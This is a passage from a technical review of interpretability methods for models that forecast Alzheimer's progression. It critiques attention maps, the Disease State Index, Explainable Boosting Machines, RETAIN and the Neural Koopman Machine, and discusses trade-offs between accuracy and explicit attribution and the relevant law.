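- The change since the first visit is zero at that visit by definition. Later visits therefore carry information about earlier ones, and a model that relied on decline could give the latest visit credit that partly belongs to the first.

The latest visit also has a separate route to the forecast, which the attention weights do not measure.

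The visit dates alone may partly reveal the outcome. Time is measured from the first visit, and the model's input includes visits up to conversion or, for stable people, up to a cut-off date matched to the converters' follow-up. Someone whose last visit came five and a half years after the first cannot have converted within five years. This may help explain the five-year AUC of 0.997 for conversion from MCI, far above the average of 0.922 in the review by Yu and colleagues. Lyu and colleagues also note that few people in this group remained unconverted late in follow-up.

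A better test would use the same cutoff date for everyone, with the model forecasting what happens afterwards from only the visits before it. The latest visit could then be one year or four years before conversion, as it could in a clinic. If the latest visit still received the most credit, the way the researchers cut the histories would be a less likely explanation.

### Parcel2Progression and agreement between maps

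*Parcel2Progression* (Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri, 2026) uses whole MRI scans. Its network divides each scan into 69 brain regions and gives the regions gate weights that sum to 1. A transformer then combines the scans from different visits, along with the patient's age at each. The best balanced accuracy in separating converters from people with stable MCI was 70.7 per cent with one scan and 78.3 per cent with all available scans.

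Part of that gain could come from the labelling. Venkatesh and colleagues kept only converters' scans from before they developed dementia, but kept every scan of stable people from their first MCI diagnosis onwards. The 291 converters had 1,393 scans, an average of 4.8 each, and the 396 stable people had 3,915, an average of 9.9 each. A long scan history therefore tends to indicate a stable person, and its length can be worked out from the ages.

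A second analysis mostly avoids this problem by using only scans up to a fixed month and leaving out anyone who had converted by then. The share of pairs ranked correctly rose from 0.69 with baseline scans to 0.77 with scans up to month 24, while three comparison models stayed between 0.63 and 0.67. This is good evidence that earlier scans help, although only 77 people converted after month 24.

To track regions over visits, Venkatesh and colleagues made two maps for each scan. The first measures saliency:

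saliency of a region = positive part of (gate weight × gradient of the class score with respect to the region's gate score)

They divide each region's saliency by the total for that scan. The second map uses attention rollout:

rollout value of a patch = visit's rollout share × patch's rollout share × gate weight at that patch

In people with Alzheimer's, the rollout and saliency maps both repeatedly highlighted the hippocampus, amygdala and nearby areas. In converters, the emphasis moved from the hippocampus and temporal lobe towards the back of the brain. In stable people, the rankings fluctuated from visit to visit. Venkatesh and colleagues call agreement between the two maps "a high-faithfulness criterion", reasoning that rollout shows where the network sends information and saliency shows what the prediction depends on.

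The formulas guarantee some of this agreement, because both contain the gate weight. If the hippocampus has a gate weight of 0.6 and another region has 0.1, the hippocampus will be six times brighter in both maps, all else equal. The maps could agree well even if the rollout shares and gradients contained no useful information. Deleting the highlighted region from a scan and rerunning the model would be a stronger test.

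Venkatesh and colleagues tested the gate weights on 10,000 artificial scans, each containing 16 simple shapes. Half of the scans had two to four strongly altered shapes, and the largest gate weights usually fell on those shapes. The network was trained only to tell altered scans from normal ones, so the result is encouraging evidence that the gates can locate an abnormality. But each artificial patient had only one scan, so the experiment did not test how attributions change over visits.

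Scaling the saliency within each scan makes changes between visits hard to interpret. If the hippocampus's saliency stays at 2 while the total for all regions falls from 10 to 4, its share rises from 20 to 50 per cent. When the total is close to zero, small random differences can also reorder the regions.

This could explain some of the fluctuation in stable people, which Venkatesh and colleagues attribute to the varied causes of stable MCI. Stable people also have about twice as many scans as converters, so the ranking has more chances to change. Comparing the two groups over the same number of visits and length of follow-up, using saliency before scaling, would show how much of the difference remains.

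## Additive models and the argument for explicit attribution

An additive model calculates its output by adding separate terms, each of which depends on one input or a small group of inputs. The simplest example is the linear model in which a small hippocampus contributed +4 points and raised tau contributed +3. The terms can also be curves, so that a drop in hippocampal volume from 6 to 5 cm³ adds far more risk than a drop from 8 to 7. Either way, nobody has to estimate the contributions afterwards, because the model calculates them to make the forecast.

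### The case for building attribution in

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for inherently interpretable models. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation of a complicated model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, the model would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model for 90 per cent of patients is wrong for the other 10 per cent, and a doctor cannot tell which patients those are.

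An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so the approximation could have attributed their effects to race. Similarly, an explanation might credit the entorhinal cortex when the network used only the hippocampus.

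The claim that explanations must be wrong fits methods like LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one, but it is too strong for Shapley values. A Shapley value summarises the model, and a summary can be correct even though it leaves things out. However, several different summaries are correct at once. Depending on the convention, amyloid and tau could receive 4 and 9 points or 10 and 3, and users rarely know which convention their software follows. Martin and colleagues found that gradient-based heatmap methods gave similar results on dementia scans, but methods that agree can share the same errors.

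For an additive model with one input per term, SHAP with independent replacement returns the model's own terms, each minus its average over the background sample, so a post hoc method is exact here. The attribution is trustworthy mainly because of the model's form. Whether the contributions are computed during the forecast or after it matters much less.

Rudin also prefers such models for practical reasons. Doctors often know something that isn't in the model's inputs. Suppose a patient did badly on a memory test because of a new sleeping pill. With an additive model, the doctor can see how many points came from that test and discount them. In a deep network, changing one score can alter the effect of all the others, so the doctor would have to rerun the model with a guess at the true score.

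Data entry errors are another reason for explicit attribution. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, and Rudin points out that if 1 per cent of entries contain a typing error, most forms will have at least one; for 130 items, the figure is 73 per cent. Forecasting networks with as many inputs face the same risk. An additive model doesn't prevent such errors, but a misplaced decimal point in the tau result would show up as one implausibly large term.

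### Objections and replies

Many doctors and researchers think that accuracy matters more than explanation. Doctors have long used treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still don't know exactly how lithium stabilises mood. If careful testing is enough for a drug, it could be enough for a forecast. A less accurate model could also harm patients, even if its forecasts are easier to explain.

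Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take a similar position in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that existing explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients, and recommend thorough validation inside and outside the training population. They also caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

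*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds a psychological objection: people find it hard not to read an explanation causally. Doctors may trust a poor model because its explanation confirms what they already believe, or reject a good one because its explanation conflicts with what they know. The paper proposes basing trust on validation and on studies of whether a model improves the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

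Rudin shares the complaint about unreliable explanations, but it does not apply to a model whose contributions are exact. The objection about causal reading applies to additive models just as much as to SHAP, and perhaps more, because people may take "exact" to mean "true of the disease". A doctor could easily make that mistake with the head size model.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) reply that a model can be both tested and understood. They suggest using explanations to discard implausible models before clinical trials, which are slow and expensive. They also question the comparison between models and drugs. A forecasting model may be more like a radiography machine, which hospitals let only trained specialists operate because someone has to recognise when it is going wrong.

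Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations are less useful for some kinds of data. If an explanation highlights a patient's glucose level, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, but if it highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor still doesn't know whether the model recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. They recommend a simple transparent model wherever one is good enough, and would decide case by case whether to accept any loss of accuracy.

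A well-known pneumonia example supports the case for explicit attribution but also shows its limits. Researchers who trained models to predict deaths from pneumonia found that patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk. The prediction was correct, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. Testing the model on more patients from similar hospitals would only have confirmed its accuracy. Someone who could see that asthma lowered the score might stop a hospital from using the model to decide who could safely go home, but only if they also knew how hospitals treat pneumonia patients with asthma. Without that knowledge, they would conclude that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

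This seems a good reason to want both validation and exact contributions. How much accuracy to give up for them depends on what the available models can do. Three of these models build a forecast from named terms in quite different ways.

### The Disease State Index

The Disease State Index (DSI) is not a neural network. It compares each of a patient's test results with those of people who have Alzheimer's disease and people who do not, and then takes a weighted average. Bruun, Frederiksen and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of a clinical decision support tool on prediction of progression*, give its three formulas. The first measures how closely one result, x, resembles those of people with the disease:

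fit(x) = FN(x) ÷ [FN(x) + FP(x)]

The fit is calculated by using the patient's own result as a cut-off for diagnosis. FN(x) is the number of people with Alzheimer's whom this cut-off would miss (false negatives), and FP(x) is the number of healthy people it would wrongly diagnose (false positives). For example, in a training set of 100 patients and 100 controls, if 30 patients have tau levels below the cut-off and 10 controls have levels above it, the fit is 30 ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.75. As a cut-off, a very high tau level would miss nearly all the patients and wrongly diagnose almost no controls, so its fit would be close to 1.

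The second formula measures how well the test separates the two groups:

relevance = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Sensitivity is the share of patients whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of controls whom it correctly clears. A test that gets 80 per cent of each group right has a relevance of 0.6, and one that does no better than a coin toss has a relevance of 0. The index is then

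DSI = sum of (relevance × fit) ÷ sum of relevances

It runs from 0, for someone who resembles the controls, to 1, for someone who resembles the people with Alzheimer's. Here is the calculation for an invented patient with three results:

| Test | Relevance | Fit | Relevance × fit | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word recall | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Hippocampal volume | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
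| Spinal fluid tau | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Total | 1.4 | | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The contributions in the last column add up to the index, but like any contributions, they depend on the reference value. The formula measures from 0, a perfect match with the controls on every test, so tau contributes +0.04 even though this patient's tau looks much more like a healthy person's. With the neutral value of 0.5 as the reference, word recall contributes +0.17, hippocampal volume +0.07 and tau −0.06, which is probably closer to what a doctor would want to know.

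The index leaves missing tests out of both sums. It therefore gives no credit to a value that nobody measured, unlike the recurrent networks that filled in tau at month 31. But leaving out a test changes the other contributions. Without the tau result, this patient's index would be 0.89 ÷ 1.1 = 0.81, and the contribution of word recall would rise from 0.39 to 0.49. Bruun and colleagues treat an index of at least 0.8 as a more certain classification, so skipping the one reassuring test would make this patient's forecast look more certain.

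The disease state fingerprint displays the calculation as a tree of coloured boxes. Each box's colour shows the fit, from blue for results like those of controls to red for results like those of patients, and its size shows the test's weight. A large red box therefore raises the index much more than a small one does.

The display is most useful when the index is close to 0.5. An index like this can mean that every test was ambiguous or that strong evidence pointed in opposite directions, and the colours let a doctor see which. Bruun and colleagues describe a 76-year-old woman with an index of 0.51 who got full marks on the MMSE but could recall only one word out of ten. She still had MCI two years later and was diagnosed with Alzheimer's dementia at three years.

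The fingerprint is exact about the index, but the index only indirectly forecasts progression. It learned from people who already had Alzheimer's dementia and from controls, so a contribution measures present resemblance to the disease. Bruun and colleagues followed 199 people with MCI, of whom 63 developed dementia, and 22 of those 63 had a type other than Alzheimer's. (The tool left the overall accuracy of the clinicians' own forecasts unchanged.)

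In *Data-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Dementia Using Multiclass Disease State Index Classifier*, Tolonen, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues (2018) extended the index to distinguish four types of dementia from one another and from subjective complaints alone. On 504 patients, its balanced accuracy was 82.3 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They first adjusted the automatic MRI measurements for age, sex and type of scanner, so a hippocampus counts as small only if it is small for someone of that age and sex. This reduces the kind of confusion between ageing and disease that Martin and colleagues' heatmaps showed in the ventricles.

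The index's main weakness, which Tolonen and colleagues acknowledge, is that it treats every test separately, so it can't give raised tau more weight in someone with high amyloid. Correlated biomarkers are also a problem, because two measurements of the same shrinkage count as two pieces of evidence.

### Explainable Boosting Machines

An Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) learns a curve for each input instead of a single weight. For a diagnosis or a forecast of conversion, its formula is

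log-odds = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here β is a constant and each f is a curve made from many small decision trees. During training, the EBM goes through the inputs one at a time, adding a small tree that uses only that input and corrects a little of the remaining error. After many rounds, the trees for hippocampal volume add up to one curve, which anyone can plot and read.

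The terms for pairs of inputs let an EBM represent some interactions. When the output was amyloid multiplied by tau, 6 of the 13 points belonged to neither biomarker alone. An EBM can report those 6 points on a separate line instead of splitting them between the biomarkers by convention. The number of points on that line still depends on the reference values, and a doctor has to make sense of a contribution from "amyloid and tau together".

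EBMs take a table of inputs, so a scan with millions of voxels has to be reduced to a few numbers first. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers for diagnosis*, use convolutional networks for this. An earlier version, by Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model with Deep Learning-based Imaging Biomarkers for Diagnosis*, shows how the pipeline works:

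1. A convolutional network learns to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from normal ageing using a map of the grey matter in the whole brain.
2. Occlusion, the method of covering one patch at a time, shows which areas most affect that network's output. The researchers add up the results over many people and choose the ten most influential cubes, each 30 voxels wide.
3. Ten smaller networks each learn the same diagnosis from one of the cubes. Each outputs a probability of Alzheimer's disease.
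4. The EBM receives these ten probabilities and the one from the whole brain. It learns a curve for each of the 11 and adds terms for two pairs.

For a made-up patient, an additive model might start with a constant of −0.5, then add 0.6 for the whole brain, 1.1 for the cube around the left hippocampus and −0.2 for all the other terms. The log-odds would be 1.0, a probability of 73 per cent. The cube's exact contribution to the log-odds is 1.1.

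But the attribution goes no further than the cube. Each cube contains 27,000 voxels, and the network that turns them into a probability is as hard to interpret as any other convolutional network. A reader can't tell from the +1.1 whether the network responded to a shrunken hippocampus, a widened space next to it or an artefact of image processing. If the network learned a shortcut, the EBM would attribute the shortcut's contribution to the hippocampus.

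The names of the terms can also mislead, because the term for one cube captures only part of what the tissue inside it contributed. Some cubes in the 2023 version overlap, the whole-brain network's input includes all of them, and both pair terms combine the whole brain with a cube. Shrinkage in the hippocampus can therefore raise several terms at once. Building the model also involves post hoc attribution, since occlusion is used to choose which regions get a term.

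*GL-ICNN* (Kang, Jiskoot and colleagues, 2025) simplified the pipeline by training the networks and the EBM in alternation, which cut training time from 81.3 hours to 7.8. It also divided the brain into non-overlapping cubes. A patient's attribution is the list of curve values, f₁(x₁), f₂(x₂) and so on, and the group ranking averages their absolute values. Cubes containing the hippocampus and amygdala ranked highly for diagnosis. However, each network now outputs an average of its last feature maps instead of a probability of disease. Each contribution is still exact, but it is calculated from a number whose meaning can no longer be explained to a doctor.

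The 2026 framework is much better at diagnosis than at forecasting:

| Task | AUC, ADNI | AUC, external cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising Alzheimer's disease | 0.969 | 0.871 |
| Forecasting conversion from MCI | 0.750 | 0.666 |

The external controls reported memory problems that tests could not confirm (subjective cognitive decline), which probably made diagnosis harder than in ADNI. In the external cohort, the model ranks a converter above a non-converter only two times out of three. The additive part can show exactly how it computed a forecast for someone with MCI, but that forecast is often wrong.

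### RETAIN

The DSI and the EBM have no built-in way to handle a series of visits. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed a three-stage network that handles such a series and gives a contribution for each variable at each visit.

First, it multiplies each visit's record by a matrix E to get a vector, v(t). This step is linear and uses no information from other visits. Two recurrent networks then read these vectors from the latest visit back to the first. One produces a single weight for each visit, α(t), and the weights for all the visits add up to 1. The other produces a vector of weights, β(t), whose entries lie between −1 and 1. Finally, the model adds everything up:

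log-odds = w · [α(1) β(1) × v(1) + … + α(T) β(T) × v(T)] + b

The multiplication of β(t) by v(t) goes entry by entry, w is a learned vector and b is a constant. Since v(t) is itself a sum over the variables in the record, one can expand the formula and collect the part that belongs to variable j at visit t:

contribution(t, j) = α(t) × [w · (β(t) × E(j))] × x(t, j)

E(j) is the column of E for that variable. These contributions and b add up exactly to the log-odds. Unlike attention weights, the contributions can be negative, because β and w can be.

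The sum is exact even though α and β depend on the whole record. Once the recurrent networks have run for a particular patient, α and β are fixed numbers, and the rest of the computation is multiplication and addition. The same approach fails in an ordinary recurrent network or a transformer with several layers, because the vectors in the final sum already combine information from different visits.

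Even when the contributions add up exactly, a visit's contribution may not be its full effect. Suppose a record has one variable, equal to 1 at visit 1 and 2 at visit 2, and the bracketed part of the formula is 2 for both visits. The next table shows what could happen after setting the visit 2 value to zero and rerunning the model.

| | Original record | Visit 2 set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| α for visit 1 and visit 2 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.7 and 0.3 |
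| Contribution of visit 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Contribution of visit 2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Total | 3.2 | 1.4 |

Visit 2 contributed 2.4, but removing its value lowers the total by only 1.8, because the model shifts weight to visit 1. Choi and colleagues openly define a contribution with α and β held fixed, the same choice that gave visit 1 its share in the gated recurrent network. RETAIN's arithmetic is therefore exact, but its attribution is only partly explicit, because two hard-to-interpret recurrent networks determine how much each visit counts.

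Some information affects the forecast without receiving any attribution. In one version of RETAIN, the recurrent networks also take the date of each visit as input, but the dates don't enter the final sum, so they can change every contribution without having one of their own. The same is true of any variable whose value is zero, as with the black voxels in integrated gradients.

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on predicting heart failure from American health records, using diagnoses, drugs and procedures from the previous 18 months. In one patient, old skin problems contributed little and recent heart problems contributed a lot, which is plausible. When they reversed the order of the visits but kept the same codes, the predicted risk fell from 24.7 to 9.0 per cent, so the whole difference came from the weights.

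Choi and colleagues also added two heart drugs to this patient's record. The drugs made negative contributions and the predicted risk fell to 21.7 per cent, which they took as a sign that the right medication can help reduce the patient's risk. The drugs may well help, but a contribution to the prediction is not a treatment effect. The model's developers confused the two, and a busy doctor surely could too.

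### What explicit attribution costs in accuracy

Rudin argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements. COMPAS, with its 130 or more items, predicts arrests about as well as three rules based on age, sex and previous offences. When Rudin helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on the same data. The larger gains came from noticing errors in the data, which was easier with a model that people could read. Rudin admits that good interpretable models take more computing and more expert time to build.

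Some of the same-data comparisons for the models above support Rudin's position. All the figures are AUCs.

| Task | Model with named terms | Black-box network | Simpler transparent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or normal, ADNI | 0.970 (EBM on network outputs, 2023) | 0.944 | 0.899 (EBM on brain volumes) |
| Alzheimer's or subjective decline, Dutch cohort | 0.887 (the same EBM) | 0.852 | 0.853 (EBM on brain volumes) |
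| Heart failure, American records | 0.871 (RETAIN) | 0.871 | 0.790 (logistic regression) |

The comparison in the first two rows somewhat favors the EBM, which combines 11 networks, while the black box is a single network. Averaging several networks usually improves performance, whether or not the result is interpretable. Kang and colleagues suspect that the EBM's advantage comes from combining models of different regions. In the third row, the logistic regression received only counts of each code, without their order, which may explain much of its weaker performance.

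The last column shows that making the model transparent all the way down to the input reduced accuracy in these studies. The EBM on volumes is the only model in the first two rows whose inputs a radiologist could measure, and it was clearly less accurate than the EBM on network outputs in both cohorts. Most of the accuracy in the first column therefore depends on the opaque part of the pipeline. Brain volumes did better in Dyrba and colleagues' study, where hippocampal volume alone nearly matched a convolutional network.

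The evidence is thinner for forecasting conversion. GL-ICNN had an AUC of 0.694 on ADNI, and Kang and colleagues found no significant difference between it and any other model, including the black boxes and the EBM on volumes. But they tested on a tenth of their 860 people with MCI, which would include only about 23 converters, so they could easily have missed a difference that matters. Kang and colleagues (2023) also cite an earlier EBM that used only the volumes of parts of the hippocampus and reached 0.842 for conversion. The figures come from different studies, so they don't show that volumes are better, but they give little reason to think that forecasting conversion needs a deep network.

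None of these comparisons uses repeated visits from people with MCI. RETAIN was trained on records from a health system whose patients averaged 54 visits, far more than ADNI participants have. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who tested a linear state-space model that was nearly as accurate as the minimalRNN on ADAS-Cog13 but somewhat worse on diagnosis. An additive model of several visits may therefore be nearly as accurate as a good transformer, but someone would have to build one and test both on the same patients.

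### What the law requires

Laws on medical software call for transparency in general terms but do not require additive models. Rudin notes that European data protection law gives people rights over automated decisions, but that it is unclear whether the law requires explanations to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. A heatmap that merely looks sensible might satisfy the law.

Cinà and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of a law with transparency requirements. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The DSI's fingerprint would be a natural way to meet this requirement, but a developer could argue that clear instructions, known error rates and a SHAP chart are enough.

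In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that a health professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software. This favours models whose calculations can be checked, such as an additive model of test scores. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so it would not apply to the EBM framework for MRI scans, however clear its final sum is.

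Rudin goes further and proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require anyone introducing a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. The weaker rule looks more workable for dementia because, with test groups as small as the one for GL-ICNN, a company could nearly always dispute whether two models perform equally well but could hardly object to publishing both results.

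## Deep forecasting models with partly explicit attribution

RETAIN was built for records of diagnoses and drugs. Hrusanov and colleagues designed the Neural Koopman Machine (NKM) to do something similar for Alzheimer's disease, using data from genes, spinal fluid, PET and MRI. It uses three visits to forecast the MMSE, CDR-SB and ADAS-Cog13 scores at the next one. Its developers call its attributions explicit, but its linear step lies between nonlinear networks.

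### The Koopman idea

In 1931 Bernard Koopman introduced a way to describe a nonlinear process with linear rules, by keeping track of more quantities. In a made-up disease, an amyloid index grows by 10 per cent a year and a tau index by 20 per cent, and the hippocampus loses 0.1 × amyloid × tau units of volume each year. The rule for volume loss is nonlinear because it multiplies amyloid by tau.

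We can treat the product as a quantity of its own, P, which grows by 32 per cent a year (1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32). The yearly loss is then 0.1 × P. Every rule is now multiplication by a fixed number, so a single matrix can advance all the quantities by a year.

For a patient with amyloid 3 and tau 5, P is 15 and the next year's loss is 1.5 units. The linear rule gives P a contribution of exactly 1.5 but doesn't divide it between amyloid and tau. The definition of P is still nonlinear, so dividing the contribution requires the same choice of conventions as in the first section.

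For a real disease, nobody knows which quantities to track, and an exact description may need infinitely many. The NKM learns 360 such quantities from the data.

### How the network makes a forecast

1. At each visit, five small networks encode the five types of data: genes, spinal fluid, PET, MRI and demographics. Further layers combine their outputs into one latent vector, z, of 360 numbers.
2. Attention over visits gives each of the three visits a weight, α, and averages their latent vectors in those proportions.
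3. Attention over data types gives each type a weight, β, and adds up the five encoded vectors from the latest visit.
4. A gate mixes the two results into a control vector, c.
5. A linear step moves the patient forward by one visit: z(next) = K z + c. Here z is the latest latent vector, and K is a matrix that is the same for everyone.
6. A decoder turns z(next) into the three test scores.

Training penalises errors in the predicted scores and any gap between the linear step's output and the latent vector of the actual next visit. A third penalty applies if K can multiply the length of any vector by more than 0.95. This stops long forecasts from growing without limit, but K alone would then shrink every latent vector towards zero, so it cannot produce steady decline. Hrusanov and colleagues therefore use c for long-term progression and K for short-term variation. The clinically important part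 of the forecast thus comes from the attention and the gate, which are nonlinear.

Hrusanov and colleagues also prove that errors stay bounded over many steps if the linear approximation is good. The proof covers K without c.

The matrix moves patients forward by one visit, whether the gap is six months or two years. The paper lists irregular visits as a problem for future work.

### Accuracy on ADNI

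The test used 949 ADNI participants with at least four visits each. In each of five rounds, the network trained on four-fifths of them and forecast scores for the rest. The table shows results averaged over the three cognitive scores, with the standard deviation of the correlation across rounds.

| Model | Correlation with actual scores | Average error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
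| NKM | 0.540 ± 0.024 | 3.88 | 5.68 |
| LSTM | 0.507 ± 0.031 | 4.04 | 5.60 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.493 ± 0.025 | 4.13 | 5.65 |
| Linear regression | 0.475 ± 0.038 | 4.26 | 5.68 |
| Koopman method with preset quantities | 0.371 ± 0.061 | 4.54 | 6.41 |

The NKM has the best correlation and the smallest average error. The LSTM does slightly better on root mean square error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, and linear regression, whose contributions are exact, ties with the NKM (5.680 against 5.676). The NKM's lead over the LSTM in correlation is 0.033, about as large as the variation between rounds. The lead may well be real, but comparing the models round by round would be more convincing than comparing two averages.

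The 44 inputs per visit do not include earlier test scores, so the attributions are less circular than those of models that predict a test score from the same test. But a doctor would have the earlier scores, and in TADPOLE, the last known ADAS-Cog13 score was hard to beat as a forecast. Hrusanov and colleagues don't compare the NKM with that baseline.

They did test what each component adds by removing one at a time:

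| Component removed | Correlation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.540 | – |
| Control vector | 0.418 | 0.122 |
| Attention over visits | 0.491 | 0.049 |
| Limit on K | 0.510 | 0.030 |
| Attention over data types | 0.525 | 0.015 |

Without the control vector, the network does worse than linear regression. Removing the vector also removes the two earlier visits from the equation, since K acts only on the latest one, so the 0.122 combines the effects of several removals. The 0.049 for attention over visits has the same problem, unless the earlier visits still entered the model some other way. Giving all three visits equal weight, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with words, would show how much the attention weights contribute beyond simply including the earlier visits.

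Removing attention over data types worsens the forecasts by less than the variation between rounds. Because the network forecasts about as well without the attention weights, they are a weak guide to which data types matter.

### What the weights leave out

The NKM's attention weights, α, measure only one of the three ways the latest visit affects the forecast. This problem is in addition to those of an ordinary transformer's attention weights.

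Suppose each latent vector is a single number, with values 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0 for the three visits. K is 0.9, the data-type summary is 1.0, and the gate gives half the weight to each summary.

| Visit | Attention weight α | Through the visit summary | Through the data-type summary | Through K | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 2.80 |

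The latest visit has half the attention but supplies 90 per cent of the next latent state, 2.80 out of 3.11.

The totals in the last column are more useful than the weights. They are exact once the weights and the gate are fixed, because the network builds each visit's latent vector from that visit's record alone. If the decoder were linear, the totals would convert directly into points on each test, and the NKM would give the same kind of visit contributions as RETAIN. In the paper's main text, the decoder is "a simple regression head", but in the supplement it has three layers with residual connections, so converting the 2.80 into points on ADAS-Cog13 requires choosing a convention.

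Attributing a forecast to individual biomarkers is harder still. The MRI encoder, for example, passes its measurements through layers of 180 and 120 units and rescales them as a group. A change in one region's thickness can therefore alter the effect of all the others.

It is also unclear whether the tested version had data-type weights at all. In the supplement, the control vector has no β. A different formula takes the place of the weighted sum:

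c(group) = W z + b

Here z is the latest latent vector, in which the five data types are already mixed. The supplement also gives a larger batch size than the main text (128 instead of 64) and fewer rounds of training, so the two may describe different versions of the network.

### An undefined importance score

Hrusanov and colleagues publish an importance score for each biomarker on each cognitive test, along with how often the biomarker ranked in the top ten across 50 runs. They do not define the score, but it can't simply be an attention weight. The β weights would give one number for all the spinal fluid biomarkers, but the paper singles out phosphorylated tau. Both sets of weights are also shared by all three tests, yet the published rankings differ between tests. Limbic regions appear informative for the MMSE and CDR-SB, while part of the default mode network is especially predictive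 of ADAS-Cog13.

Some further calculation must have produced these scores. If it was a gradient or a permutation test, the attribution is post hoc, and readers would need to know the reference input and how the method treats correlated biomarkers. The overall ranking is also an average over 50 runs, so it doesn't explain the forecast for any one patient.

Hrusanov and colleagues also interpreted the network by mapping its latent states. They aligned the map's axes with the volumes of the hippocampus and ventricles, and found that stable people and converters followed different paths. They suggest that these regions dominate the disease dynamics the network learned. But a 360-dimensional space will usually contain some direction that tracks any measurement related to the disease, and neither volume is among the listed inputs, which describe the cortex and head size. The map is reasonable evidence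 that the latent states reflect how advanced the disease is, but it doesn't establish what drives a forecast.

### Why MRI ranked as most stable

Most of the biomarkers that scored highly and reached the top ten most consistently came from MRI. Hrusanov and colleagues think this is probably because MRI is the test that participants repeat most often. Everyone in the study had at least three scans. Of the 949 people, 923 had repeat measurements of head size, but only 214 had repeat PET and only 107 had repeat spinal fluid measurements.

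This explanation changes what the ranking means. The researchers filled in missing values from the most similar people in the data, so for most participants at least some of the three spinal fluid records must be estimates. A low rank for tau could mean that tau does little to predict future decline, or that the training data contained few measured changes in it. As with the filled-in values in recurrent networks, some of the importance assigned to tau may also come from other measurements, such as the MRI scan that helped to identify the similar people.

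MRI also has an advantage in numbers, because it supplies 18 of the 25 biomarker inputs. A top ten drawn from them at random would contain about seven MRI inputs.

One could test the explanation by hiding MRI values until they are as scarce as spinal fluid values, then retraining the model. If cortical thickness still ranked highest, its rank would be stronger evidence about the disease.

### Two readings of head size

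Head size, or intracranial volume, also appeared to be useful. Hrusanov and colleagues suggest that this reflects brain reserve, meaning that people with larger brains may tolerate more damage before they show symptoms. Frequent measurement is a poor explanation here, because an adult's head size does not change, so repeat measurements add almost nothing to the first.

In *Is intracranial volume a suitable proxy for brain reserve?*, van Loenhoud, Groot and colleagues (2018) pooled six studies covering 2,262 people. At a given level of pathology, people with larger heads did slightly better on cognitive tests (standardised effect 0.10, 95 per cent interval 0.05 to 0.16). The three largest studies that did not adjust for pathology found no association. Van Loenhoud and colleagues conclude that head size has no detectable direct effect but acts as a buffer between damage and symptoms.

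A suppressor variable, which predicts little alone but improves the forecast once another input is in the model, can produce a similar pattern. Researchers routinely correct brain measurements for head size, and van Loenhoud and colleagues question whether head size can serve both as that correction and as a measure of reserve.

The direction of the effect could help separate the two readings. If the network uses head size to correct a brain volume, a larger head with the same volume means more lost tissue and a worse forecast. If head size instead reflects reserve, a larger head with the same damage means a better forecast. The published importance scores give only the size of the effect, but someone with the trained network could find its direction by raising head size in a patient's record and rerunning the forecast.

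There are reasons to doubt both readings for this particular network:

- **Correction:** Voevodskaya, Simmons and colleagues (2014), in *The effects of intracranial volume adjustment approaches on multiple regional MRI volumes*, describe the adjustment of volumes as important for estimating atrophy. But the NKM's other MRI inputs are cortical thicknesses, and *Regional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Measures for Multivariate Analysis in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that thickness should not be adjusted for head size. The network may have had little to correct.
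- **Reserve:** *The role of cognitive and brain reserve in memory decline* followed cognitively normal adults and found no relationship between head size and how fast their memory declined.

However, the NKM forecasts a score rather than a rate of decline. People with larger brains may have started with higher scores, which is one of the models of reserve that van Loenhoud and colleagues discuss. They also note that sex and overall atrophy bias automated estimates of head size, so the network could be using head size, which is supposed to be fixed, as a proxy for either one.

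### HINT-AD and named speech markers

*HINT-AD* (Han, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses markers that a person can check. Its transformer detects signs of early or late MCI in recordings of people describing a picture. It identifies the current stage and does not forecast.

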